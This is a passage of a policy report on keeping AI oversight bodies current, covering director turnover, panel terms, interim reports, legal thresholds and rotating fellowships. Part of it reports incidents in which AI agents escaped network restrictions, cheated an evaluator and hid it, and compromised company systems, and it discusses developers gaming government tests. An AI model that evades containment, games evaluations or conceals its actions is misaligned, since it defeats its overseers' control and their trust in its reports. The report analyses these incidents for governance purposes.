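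The centre did not stop assessing new models when its director left. Fall's resignation became public on 20 July, and Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'*, dates the British and American assessment of Kimi K3 to 23 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that Moonshot AI had released the model a week earlier, on 16 July, and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The speed of this assessment isn't directly comparable with that of the GLM-5.2 assessment, because this was a preliminary study of cyber ability that two institutes shared.

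The most likely explanation is that the specialists stayed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in the summer of 2026, cited two sources who said that testing and research continued as before. It named Paul Christiano, a former head of model alignment at OpenAI, as the centre's head of AI safety. This is evidence against the idea that an organisation's expertise lies mainly with the people at the top. Turnover may still do harm, because a few quick assessments can't show what the centre would have achieved under a stable director.

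The centre's influence suffered more visibly, although turnover was only one possible cause. Transformer reported that the centre had only a peripheral part in the administration's decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities, but the results appear to have had little effect on the decision.

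The effect of turnover on independence is harder to judge. Burns didn't hold the job long enough to publish an unwelcome finding, so his removal doesn't show that the White House punished one. Khanna's letter cited reports that the White House had also ousted Fall, which conflicts with the official account, reported by Axios, that Fall's appointment was temporary. Either way, the next director will know that the job offers little security, which may discourage candour.

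The plan for three of the centre's senior officials to answer to the White House adds to the concern. According to the report that Reuters relayed in October 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the job and Fall took over. A White House official explained the move by saying that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

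This explanation has some merit. If officials who test models work beside those who decide what to do about them, test results can inform decisions sooner, which reduces lag. The critics in ABC News's November story, however, feared that the same closeness would lead to findings being softened in deference to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Neither news report describes a finding that the White House changed, but the centre had by then stopped publishing its research, so outsiders would have struggled to detect such a change.

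A fixed term for the director would address only part of the problem. In March 2026, the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) urged that the centre be able to protect its mission from political turnover. A bill before the House Science Committee in June would write the centre into law for five years. Under the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the Commerce Secretary would appoint a suitably experienced director, who could publish evaluations and send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The clause on the director sets no term of office and gives no protection from dismissal, so the director's job would be no more secure than it is now.

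### Keeping a panel current within a fixed term

A body can bring in new knowledge without shortening everyone's term. The table shows what the EU panel's founding regulation, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454, allows.

| Method | Position under the regulation |
|---|---|
| Renewal | Allowed, with no limit on how often; the chair and vice-chair may renew those roles once |
| Staggered terms | No provision; members serve two years, and replacements serve only the time left |
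| Reserve list | Required; valid until the panel's term ends |
| Mid-term replacement | Allowed after dismissal, a procedure that also covers resignation |
| Moving a task to another member | Required if the first member can no longer do it effectively |
| Renewal conditional on recent work | Neither required nor prohibited |

The limit of one renewal in Article 5 applies only to the chair and vice-chair. A chair can hold that role for two full terms, or four years, while an ordinary member could in principle serve for a decade if the Commission kept renewing the appointment under Article 4.

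If the Commission staggered terms by appointing 30 people to two-year terms each June, the average time in office would vary between 6 and 18 months. With a single intake of 60, it rises from zero to 24 months, then drops back to zero if nobody stays. The long-run average is 12 months in both cases, so staggering doesn't make a panel more current overall. It does prevent the panel from consisting entirely of beginners or entirely of people near the end of their terms.

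The European Commission would probably have to amend the regulation to stagger terms formally, but it could get some of the benefit in 2028 by renewing about half of the members and replacing the rest. Even then, if the next selection round takes as long as the first, the next call for applicants will have to open in June 2027, barely a year into the current term. Under the existing call, members remain until their term ends "or until replaced". This ambiguous wording might let them stay on if the new appointments are late.

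Replacing one member halfway through is quicker, because the Commission can draw on a reserve list of qualified applicants whom it didn't appoint. But those people applied by September 2025, so someone who joins from the list in early 2028 will have had their expertise checked more than two years earlier. People on the list must update their declarations of interest when their circumstances change, but the regulation doesn't require them to show that their knowledge is still current. The Commission can open a new call "where necessary", but that takes longer.

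For most technical questions, reassigning the task is simpler than replacing the member. A member who can no longer do a task effectively must tell the Commission, which then appoints a colleague to do it. The member keeps their seat, and the Commission doesn't need to decide whether they are generally out of date. But the rule depends on members recognising their own limits, which is hard when they don't know what they have missed.

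Conditional renewal would address that weakness. In its next call, the Commission could require members who want to stay to show recent work in their field, such as an evaluation they ran or research they published in the past year. This would fit the regulation's purpose, since it already requires "up-to-date" expertise at selection. The condition would need to vary by subject, because a specialist in cyber attacks may fall behind within months, while an expert on fundamental rights may stay current for longer.

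The Commission should also publish the standard before the term starts and have someone outside the AI Office apply it. Otherwise the office could use a vague test of up-to-date knowledge to drop members who had sent it unwelcome alerts.

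## Interim reports, emergency meetings and scheduled reviews

An oversight body can update its judgments without changing its members. Someone gathers newer evidence, the members discuss it, and the body publishes a revised conclusion. These reviews can follow a schedule or respond to events. A body that waits for a scheduled review may ignore an important new model for months, while one that waits for an event may overlook steady progress that never causes an emergency.

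### Updates set by the calendar

In the International AI Safety Report, independent experts survey research on general-purpose AI for policymakers, with the backing of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The first edition came out in January 2025. By October, the report's leaders had concluded that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report" (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, 2025). So they added two shorter Key Updates, on 15 October and in November 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *First key update*, 2025). The second full report followed in early 2026.

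An official who relied on the January edition in the autumn would have missed at least two developments. According to Bengio and colleagues, between January and August the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete half the time increased from about 40 minutes of human work to over two hours. Several companies had also released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

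The age of the evidence in a regular report depends on how often the report appears and on how long before publication its authors stop collecting data. For a reader who may open it on any day between editions:

average age of evidence ≈ gap before publication + half the interval between editions

If a yearly report is published one month after its evidence cutoff, its evidence is seven months old on average when people read it. The best score on the Epoch index rises about 8 points in that time. Publishing every four months cuts the average age to three months, during which the score rises about 3.5 points. Monthly publication would reduce that difference by less than 2 more points and require four times as many reports as publishing every four months.

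The UN panel's preliminary report of 1 July 2026 shows how much can happen between a report's data cutoff and its publication. Co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters at the launch that the members had written it in about a month and a half and that its figures ran through May, so they predate the June release of Claude Fable 5. One reporter said the US government had taken the model away and allowed it back only the night before.

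The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) said its first comprehensive report would follow in 2027, with regular assessments and thematic briefs as the technology changed. It has since published at least two briefs. One, dated 21 September, is about AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human oversight. The other is about how countries can build their own AI capacity, and the UN Innovation Network's library dates it to 20 November (UNIN, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*). In July the panel had named the environment, child safety and governance instruments among its likely subjects, so events and governments' needs seem to have changed the order in which it covered subjects.

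### Comparing an old figure with a new one

Updating a benchmark score is harder than it looks. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) said that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, an apparent gain of 29 points in about six months.

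Anthropic's figure is for a model with tools, which can include web search and code execution. The UN panel took its 45% from a leaderboard run by the company Scale AI and did not say whether the models had tools, so some of the 29-point difference may come from the tools. An official can conclude that the best AI systems now score above 45% on this exam, but not that the models themselves improved by 29 points.

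The same problem arises between two reports that share a leader. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, yet the published figures for early 2025 differ:

| Benchmark | Early 2025, Bengio and colleagues | October 2025, Bengio and colleagues | Early 2025, UN panel | 2026, UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 5% | about 25% | 8% | 45% |
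| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | about 10% | about 25% | 19% | 88% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | about 75% (December 2024) | 85% | no figure | about 95% |

Different models, different set-ups or later re-runs could explain the gaps. Taking the starting point from one source and the end point from the other would put the gain on FrontierMath at 78 points, while the UN panel's own figures give 69. The exam can also change. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam have issued a refined version with 1,000 questions. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on this version. That score can't extend the old series because it comes from a different test.

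An interim report should print the test conditions beside each score. Otherwise readers can't tell whether next year's score measures the same thing.

### Updates triggered by an event

The September brief responded to an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

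The UN panel published its brief seven to twelve weeks after the activity ended, depending on the day in July. It drew on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR. Waiting for the 2027 report would have taken months longer.

For a qualified alert from the EU panel, Article 90 of the AI Act and the panel's founding regulation together set out these steps:

1. **Grounds.** The panel must have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the legal conditions for a model with systemic risk.
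2. **Drafting.** Members set out the facts and their reasons, and give a contact at the company.
3. **Vote and decision.** If a majority of the panel supports the alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act.
4. **Investigation.** After informing the AI Board, a committee of representatives from the member states, the Commission may demand information from the company and evaluate the model.
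5. **Measures.** If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission may require the company to reduce it. It can also restrict the model or have it withdrawn. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Only the AI Office's decision has a fixed deadline. Members can take as long as they need to draft an alert and vote on it, and an investigation can take even longer. A quick alert therefore depends mostly on whether a few members already know the subject well enough to write it.

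The Commission can question a company without an alert, and it seems to have acted without one in the autumn of 2026. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. According to the Commission, the meeting covered the monitorability of models, recursive self-improvement, and incidents in which developers lost control of models. Monitorability is how well people can follow what a model is doing, for example by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers.

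The published outcome is a set of questions that panel members contributed to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November. The AI Office asked the companies to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in response. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a news report that the Commission also asked about signs that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

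Neither account mentions a question on recursive self-improvement. The closest published follow-up is a stocktake that the AI Office presented to the Advisory Forum on 16 November. It covered the automation of AI research, capabilities and incidents. The AI Board heard a technological stocktake two days later and expects to meet again in early March.

Contributing questions is quicker than issuing an alert because members don't have to win a vote on a finished document. It also gives them less independence, since the AI Office decides which questions to include in its requests, whereas members can send an alert even if the AI Office doesn't want one. The companies themselves supply the answers. An open letter that Uuk summarises points out that the EU's most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to check them.

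Knowing more about an incident doesn't settle whether the law covers it. On the day of the special meeting, Virkkunen called the EU's rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). But Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, found legal experts who questioned how far the EU's powers reach, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether they cover models that escape during testing. Timing is a further complication, because OpenAI's agents had done their damage by the end of July and the EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

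### What event triggers miss

An event can prompt an update only if someone notices and reports it. OpenAI's agents tried to conceal some of what they did, and if they had concealed it better, there might have been nothing to report. The AI Office may learn of incidents that never became public by asking about all breaches of containment, but only at the companies it asks. Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to Soares, but the Commission's account of its requests names only OpenAI and Anthropic.

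Gradual progress is even easier to overlook. A benchmark score can rise for a year without any single release looking like an emergency, and by the end the models may be able to do something officials assume they can't.

A body could cover this gap by tying its reviews to a measure of progress. For example, it could reopen its main judgments each time the best score on the Epoch index rises by 5 points. At the current rate of 14 points a year, it would do so about every four months, and more often if progress sped up. A model's safeguards may weaken while its score stays the same, so the body would still need to respond to incidents.

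### Revising legal thresholds

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can amend the 10²⁵ threshold for training computation and add benchmarks and other indicators through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. It must do so when necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient.

The Commission consults experts from the member states before it adopts a delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. On the current trend, the best score on the Epoch index rises by 3.5 to 7 points during those three to six months. The Commission can avoid this wait by designating a single model, and a qualified alert can prompt it to do so.

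Under the Act, a company whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment from six months after the designation if it has new and detailed reasons. This is sensible because a model that was exceptional at release may be ordinary several generations later. But the company has a commercial motive to ask for a lighter classification, while a heavier one depends on an official or panel member noticing that it is needed.

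Other rules set dates for review:

| Rule | What people must review | When | Who can make the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51 | The 10²⁵ threshold and other indicators | When necessary | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| EU code of practice | Each company's safety framework | At least every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it | The company |
| California's SB 53 | The definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer | By 1 January 2027, then every year | The state legislature, on a department's advice |

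Developers can sign the EU code of practice to show how they comply with the Act. A signatory must reassess its framework when it has reasonable grounds to think the framework inadequate, and after a year even if nothing has gone wrong. Signatories must also generally update their report to the AI Office on their most capable models at least every six months. The Act sets no date for reviewing the code itself, and the AI Office is to encourage reviews "as appropriate".

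SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and its first recommendations are due within weeks. Because the date is fixed, anyone can see whether the department has met it, but lawmakers may ignore its advice and leave the threshold unchanged. The European Commission can update the EU's threshold without new primary legislation, but it has no deadline for doing so.

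### Accuracy, consensus and attention

Publishing quickly can reduce accuracy, though the September brief suggests that it affects facts less than interpretation. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued the brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), contains nearly the same sentence twice in one quotation, an error that won't affect anyone's decisions.

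The more serious complaint is that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a flaw in the model. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that OpenAI's agents did what the company had built them to do, because it gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly. They also say the panel neglected legal liability as a remedy, and they object to wording that gives agents human motives, such as the statement that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward".

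Part of this criticism goes too far. The panel wrote in its press release that the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and it explained in the brief that words like "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour. But it also called the agents' own goals the more serious concern, and that ranking is disputable. A later brief could have compared the incident with Google's, which became public only three days before the brief was published, but it would have reached governments after their meeting in New York.

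The panel's promise to post revised versions of the brief at the same address, with earlier versions listed below, is a good safeguard against early mistakes. An official who records which version supported a decision can check whether a later correction affects it. If the panel replaced the text without notice, the official might never learn about the change.

Consensus need not be slow, since forty people from 37 countries agreed on the preliminary report in six weeks. But it tends to leave out claims on which the evidence is new and disputed, and officials often most need to hear about those claims early. Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. The UN panel can reduce this problem by describing its disagreements, which its mandate allows. The EU panel's majority rule suits urgent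 warnings better, since 29 of its 60 members can oppose an alert without blocking it.

Attention may be the scarcest of the three. Bengio sits on the EU panel and leads both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report. This helps new evidence travel between the bodies, but in an emergency all three will need him at once. Readers' time is limited too. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the Safety Report and the UN panel together produced at least seven reports, updates and briefs, and a small ministry may have only one person to read them.

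Emergencies can also delay the work that would prepare a panel for later ones. The EU panel first met in person on 23 November, when members spent the afternoon deciding the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. By then, almost a quarter of their two-year term had passed, and they had already held an emergency meeting on one of those subjects.

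## Rotating fellowships and secondments

An oversight body can also borrow specialists who already know the newest models. They join the staff for a year or two, do technical work and leave before their knowledge goes out of date, while panel members and directors keep their posts. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, has filled part of its staff this way since the 1970s. Its record is the best available evidence on what borrowed specialists cost and who benefits.

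### Who pays, and where the specialist goes next

A rotating fellowship is a time-limited post that passes to someone new when the fellow leaves. An outside organisation often pays the fellow, who has no guaranteed job afterwards. In a secondment, the specialist keeps a job with their existing employer and normally returns to it. That employer usually keeps paying the salary, and the host oversight body may reimburse it. In a fixed-term appointment, the host employs the specialist until a date set in the contract. The host directs the daily work in all three arrangements.

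The US Government Accountability Office's *A Workforce Strategy and Evaluation of Results* (2018) reports that most of the scientists the National Science Foundation (NSF) borrows come under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970. They stay on their university's payroll, and NSF reimburses most of the cost. Others take unpaid leave from their university and draw a salary from NSF as temporary federal employees, for one year with a possible second. They too have a university job to return to, so anyone worried about divided loyalty has to consider where a specialist will work next as well as who pays them now.

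The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, advertised a post that people could take for 12 to 24 months on a fixed term, on loan or on secondment. The advert, reposted on the job site Jobijoba, listed a salary of £85,000 to £115,000.

### Schemes open to AI specialists

UK AISI still provides for secondments. Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, says secondees' benefits may differ from those of full-time employees, but not how many secondees there are. The government has scrapped the science department that founded the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), and the official page *AI Security Institute* now places it in the Cabinet Office.

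Speed was the institute's main difficulty in hiring. The specialists it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). British law normally requires fair and open competition for civil service jobs, but the Commission can make exceptions that let departments bring in scarce skills for a fixed period. From 2024 the Commission tried "class approvals" with the institute. It approved a type of role and a selection method once, and the institute could then hire a small number of people within those limits. Candidates still had several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission later raised the department's allowance and extended the method to other organisations, but it doesn't report how long the institute now takes to hire.

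In the United States, the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal offices, Congress and think tanks. Rutgers University's careers service says the fellowship funds one to two years of full-time work, and that applications for posts starting in 2027 close on 30 August 2026. The 2025 cohort had 27 fellows, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026) lists the Commerce Department, which houses the American testing centre, among past hosts but does not name the offices involved.

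TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, is also still running. Its *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows in the sixteenth cohort, ten with individual members and five with committees, and mentions AI in the work descriptions of nine. Both programmes follow a pattern that the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) set in 1973, when it began placing scientists in congressional offices for a year. These fellows help the people who write laws about AI, but most fellows will never test a model themselves.

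An American agency could bring in testers through Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignments. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the parties can extend it to four. Eligible home employers include universities, state and local governments, certain non-profits and federally funded research centres. Commercial AI companies are not on the Government Accountability Office's list of eligible employers, so the law offers no obvious way for an agency to borrow someone whom a frontier developer still employs.

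In early 2026 the American testing centre, then called CAISI, planned to bring in outside experts through federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026), which reports these plans, doesn't mention the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). At least one of the centre's early officials came on a temporary basis. MeriTalk reported that Conrad Stosz arrived on assignment from the White House budget office in April 2024 and took a permanent job as head of policy four months later.

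### How long a specialist should stay

A short stay keeps knowledge fresh but uses up much of the time in learning the job. Suppose an office replaces its fellows one at a time at even intervals. Each stays for T months and needs r months to become fully productive. At any moment their time in the job is spread evenly between zero and T, so:

average time since arrival = T ÷ 2

fully productive share = (T − r) ÷ T

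The table assumes a learning period of six months. Its last column also assumes that each post is vacant for three months between fellows, so the productive share of the post's time becomes (T − r) ÷ (T + 3).

| Length of stay | Average time since arrival | Fully productive share | Share with a three-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 50% | 40% |
| 24 months | 12 months | 75% | 67% |
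| 48 months | 24 months | 87.5% | 82% |

Lengthening the term from one year to two raises the productive share by 25 percentage points and the average time since arrival by six months. Lengthening it from two years to four raises the productive share by another 12.5 points and the average time since arrival by another 12 months.

Which length is best depends on how quickly a fellow's knowledge loses value. Suppose it loses a fixed fraction c of its original value every month after arrival, and a fellow contributes nothing until the learning period ends. Leaving vacancies aside, the stay with the highest average contribution is:

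best T = √(2r ÷ c − r²)

With a learning period (r) of six months, a one-year stay is best only if a fellow's knowledge loses about 6.7% of its original value each month, or four-fifths over the year. Two years is best at a loss of about 2% a month, and four years at about 0.5%. A fellow who tests new models every week should lose far less than 6.7% a month, because the work itself brings new knowledge. One-year posts therefore look too short for most testing jobs, unless the fellow can do without the six months of learning, as might someone who comes to run one familiar kind of test.

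The model leaves out some drawbacks of rotation. It assumes steady replacement, but fellows often start together, as TechCongress's do. With one-year posts and a six-month learning period, the yearly average would still be 50%, but any advice needed in the first six months would come from fellows who were still learning. Permanent staff also spend time teaching each new arrival, and a fellow with no job to return to may spend the last months looking for one.

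A fellow's technical knowledge can age during recruitment. Horizon's 2026 cohort trained from January to March and looked for hosts in April and May, according to PCDN's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. If the next cohort follows the same timetable, about nine months will separate the August deadline from the first summer placements, slightly more than the wait between the EU panel's deadline and its appointments. Fellows can limit this loss by keeping their old jobs during the training, which is part-time. Someone who left a laboratory at the deadline and later took a one-year post would, on average over that year, have been away from laboratory work for 15 months, compared with six if the post had started immediately.

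Security vetting can delay or exclude people. UK AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, and some of its roles need no vetting. The others usually require at least two years of recent UK residence for the lower levels of clearance and ten years for the highest. A researcher who has just arrived from California may know the newest models well but be unable to work on the most sensitive tests. Faster vetting wouldn't help, because the rule concerns where they have lived.

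### Did the agency gain, or the university?

NSF calls its borrowed scientists rotators. Most serve as programme directors, who organise the expert review of grant applications and decide which to fund. The usual argument for rotators, as for AI fellows, is that they bring current knowledge from active research.

The most careful study of the scheme, *Learning by Seconding* by Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein, examines what happened to rotators' university colleagues after the rotators came home. It covers rotators who served at NSF for up to two years between 2004 and 2009, and compares their colleagues with scientists in departments that had no rotator, matching people and departments on field, department size and citation record. To isolate what colleagues learned from the rotator, the study includes only scientists who had won no NSF money in the five years before the secondment.

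The strictest comparison covered 431 scientists. In the five years after a rotator returned, the rotator's colleagues raised about $138,000 more from NSF than the comparison group's record would predict. This effect was about twice the $69,000 that the comparison scientists raised on average. Most of the increase came in the second and third years.

The researchers looked at rotators who moved to a different university after their time at NSF, and found no sign that NSF staff had produced these figures by favouring a former colleague's department. Their interviews suggested that advice from rotators was the reason. Rotators steered colleagues towards suitable programmes, explained what reviewers wanted and commented on drafts. Six of ten interviewees without earlier NSF funding called this help valuable, while all five who already had funding said they hadn't needed it.

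The sample included only 37 of the 203 rotators who fitted the dates. The researchers could build full professional histories for 50, then lost 13 of them, mainly because their departments didn't publish staff histories. The 37 resembled the rest in publications, age and funding, but may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. A later paper, *The value of insiders as mentors* (Hoenen and Kolympiris, 2020), found a similar benefit for younger academics. New assistant professors raised materially more research money within two years of a rotator's return than three control groups did.

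Both papers show a gain for the home employer. Neither tests whether NSF chose better research because of its rotators, which is what matters to an oversight body. The data from Kolympiris et al. also give some reason to doubt that rotators bring current knowledge. In the five years before they left for NSF, rotators published about nine articles each, against 23 for their colleagues, although earlier in their careers they had published slightly more. They had also finished their doctorates 21 years before, on average. They held more NSF grants than their colleagues, so they hadn't abandoned research. But people willing to leave the laboratory for two years may already be spending less time in it.

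By 2018, NSF had not fully evaluated what rotators contributed to its work. Officials told GAO that this was difficult because rotators worked alongside permanent staff in the same jobs. NSF's later *Rotator Study* (Freyman 2022) found that rotators were coming from a wider range of institutions and states, with the number of unrepresented states falling from 11 to six between 2016 and 2020. That wider range helps an agency that wants links across the country, but it doesn't show whether rotators made better decisions than permanent staff.

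The evidence on cost is firmer. NSF's inspector general examined the 184 rotators in post in August 2012 and found that they cost $6.7 million a year more than permanent employees would have, or over $36,000 each. In *Is NSF Properly Managing its Rotating Staff?*, Lerner (2015) told Congress that NSF matched rotators' university salaries, even when they exceeded the federal limit. Fifty-four rotators earned more than $179,700, then the maximum for a federal employee at NSF, and one earned $301,247. NSF also paid for temporary living expenses and, in some cases, lost consulting income.

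From 2017, NSF required universities to pay 10% of the salary and benefits of new rotators, unless it granted a waiver. Freyman found that by 2019 and 2020 rotators cost less than comparable federal staff, partly because federal staff had become more expensive. Her comparison leaves out living expenses and research travel. GAO put daily living payments alone at $3.1 million in 2017, so permanent staff may still have cost less overall. An AI oversight body would probably face a wider salary gap than NSF did, because it competes with AI companies as well as universities.

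Supporters of term limits often point to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for risky military research. Its programme managers usually serve three to five years and have wide freedom to start and stop projects. DARPA and the armed forces clearly gained from its successes, which include the network from which the internet grew. How much the term limits contributed is unknown, because DARPA has few permanent programme managers for comparison and also has a large budget and a customer in the Pentagon. Its record shows that an agency can do outstanding work with constant turnover, but not that the managers' previous employers benefited.

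One NSF practice is worth copying whatever the balance of benefits from rotation. The agency let staff spend up to 50 of 250 working days a year on their own research, and rotators made heavy use of this. An AI tester on secondment could likewise spend a day a week on their own research, which would slow the ageing of knowledge that the model describes. This would take a fifth of the tester's time, plus travel. It would also maintain the tester's ties to a home institution, which are the source of the most serious objection to secondments.

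### Conflicts of interest

A specialist on loan may make decisions that affect the employer they will return to. To prevent this, NSF bars rotators from applying for its grants during their secondment and from handling proposals from recent collaborators. Some restrictions continue after they leave.

Lerner described how these rules failed in the case of one rotator who arrived in March 2012. The rotator's university had worried before she started that her job might stop it from winning grants, but nobody at NSF drew up a plan for managing the conflict. She reviewed proposals that included letters of support from her university, one of which she had written. She also approved a grant in which she had a conflict. NSF told her to take its ethics course, and she finished it on the last permitted day, in December, nine months after she started. The case shows that NSF had rules that would have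 worked if someone had applied them on her first day, though a single case can't show how common such failures are.

An AI oversight body can sensibly respond by choosing home employers carefully and writing the plan before the specialist arrives. A university researcher with no funding from a developer can test that developer's models without much difficulty, but someone on secondment from the developer can't, however honest they are, because the company will decide their next promotion. The EU panel's ban on current employees of AI providers follows the same reasoning. Even resigning from a developer doesn't remove every suspicion, as Collin Burns found at the American centre, and the person can still go back later.

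The findings of Kolympiris and colleagues point to a danger besides favours. Universities gained because rotators returned knowing what NSF wanted to see. One told the researchers, "I came back knowing how funding decisions were made." This is harmless or even useful to NSF, which receives better proposals. But a tester who goes to work for an AI company would bring similar knowledge of which abilities the government tests, how it words the tasks and which results cause concern. The company could use that knowledge to make a model safer, or only to make it look safer on the government's tests. An oversight body can limit the harm by changing its tests after a specialist leaves and by keeping some tests from short-term staff. Both precautions take time, and the second makes the specialist less useful.

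### Loss of memory

Constant turnover means staff are always teaching newcomers how the organization works. Lerner reported that rotators faced a steep learning curve because few had worked in government before, and that turnover was worst among senior leaders.

NSF dealt with part of this problem by pairing temporary leaders with permanent deputies. In October 2024, rotators held six of the eight top posts in its research directorates and half of the 36 division head posts, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025). Of the 35 deputies to those leaders, 34 were permanent federal employees. When NSF later put career staff in charge of seven directorates, it chose people who had all been deputies there and had worked at the agency for anywhere from five to more than twenty years. A testing institute could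 do the same in each technical team by pairing a temporary leader with a permanent engineer who knows why the last set of tests was designed as it was.

Hosts can also keep the people they borrow. Binghamton University says over 90% of Horizon's alumni have moved to full-time jobs in policy and government. Stosz made a similar move within four months. This preserves institutional memory, but a fellow who becomes a career official no longer returns to research, so the host loses some of the fresh knowledge that justified the scheme. Sometimes people stay in government but leave the body that needs their knowledge. UKTN reported in August 2026 that Adam Beaumont, UK AISI's interim director, was returning to a previous position at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

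### Dependence on outside funders

Fellowships cost the host little because outside funders pay for them. According to Longterm Wiki, Horizon received $2.9 million in early funding from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, and its fellows receive a stipend of $113,000. Both funders have supported work on the risks of advanced AI, so a critic could object that people with a view on AI policy are paying for the staff who advise on it.

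The host chooses whom to accept and directs the work, so a funder can't tell a fellow what to write. The funder's influence comes from selecting the applicants whom hosts meet. An office that takes several fellows from one programme could find that they share assumptions about which risks matter, even if each works independently. Taking fellows from programmes with different funders and publishing who pays each fellow would help. A regulator's decisions can lead to fines, so it would be safer for it to pay specialists from public money.

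Public funding is also uncertain. *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates* (Zhang, 2026) reports that NSF's leaders decided in 2025 to cut the number of rotators from nearly 400 to about 70. The agency's chief management officer later said that leaders had not renewed temporary staff whose skills were a poor match for the administration's priorities. A host that relies on short appointments can lose most of its specialists without dismissing anyone. At the American testing centre, which ABC News called tiny, even a few unrenewed posts could end work on a whole subject.

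### Advice without authority

The last objection, that borrowed specialists can advise but not decide, applies to congressional fellows, who work for an elected member or a committee, but less to people on loan to agencies. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal staffing rules, said in 2022 that non-federal employees may lead projects, assign work and set deadlines, but may not rate, reward or discipline federal employees. NSF still had rotators working as supervisors in October 2024. They held 27 of its 279 supervisory posts, and 827 people, or 41% of the workforce, were below them in the chain of command. NSF told Zhang that it no longer has any non-federal supervisors.

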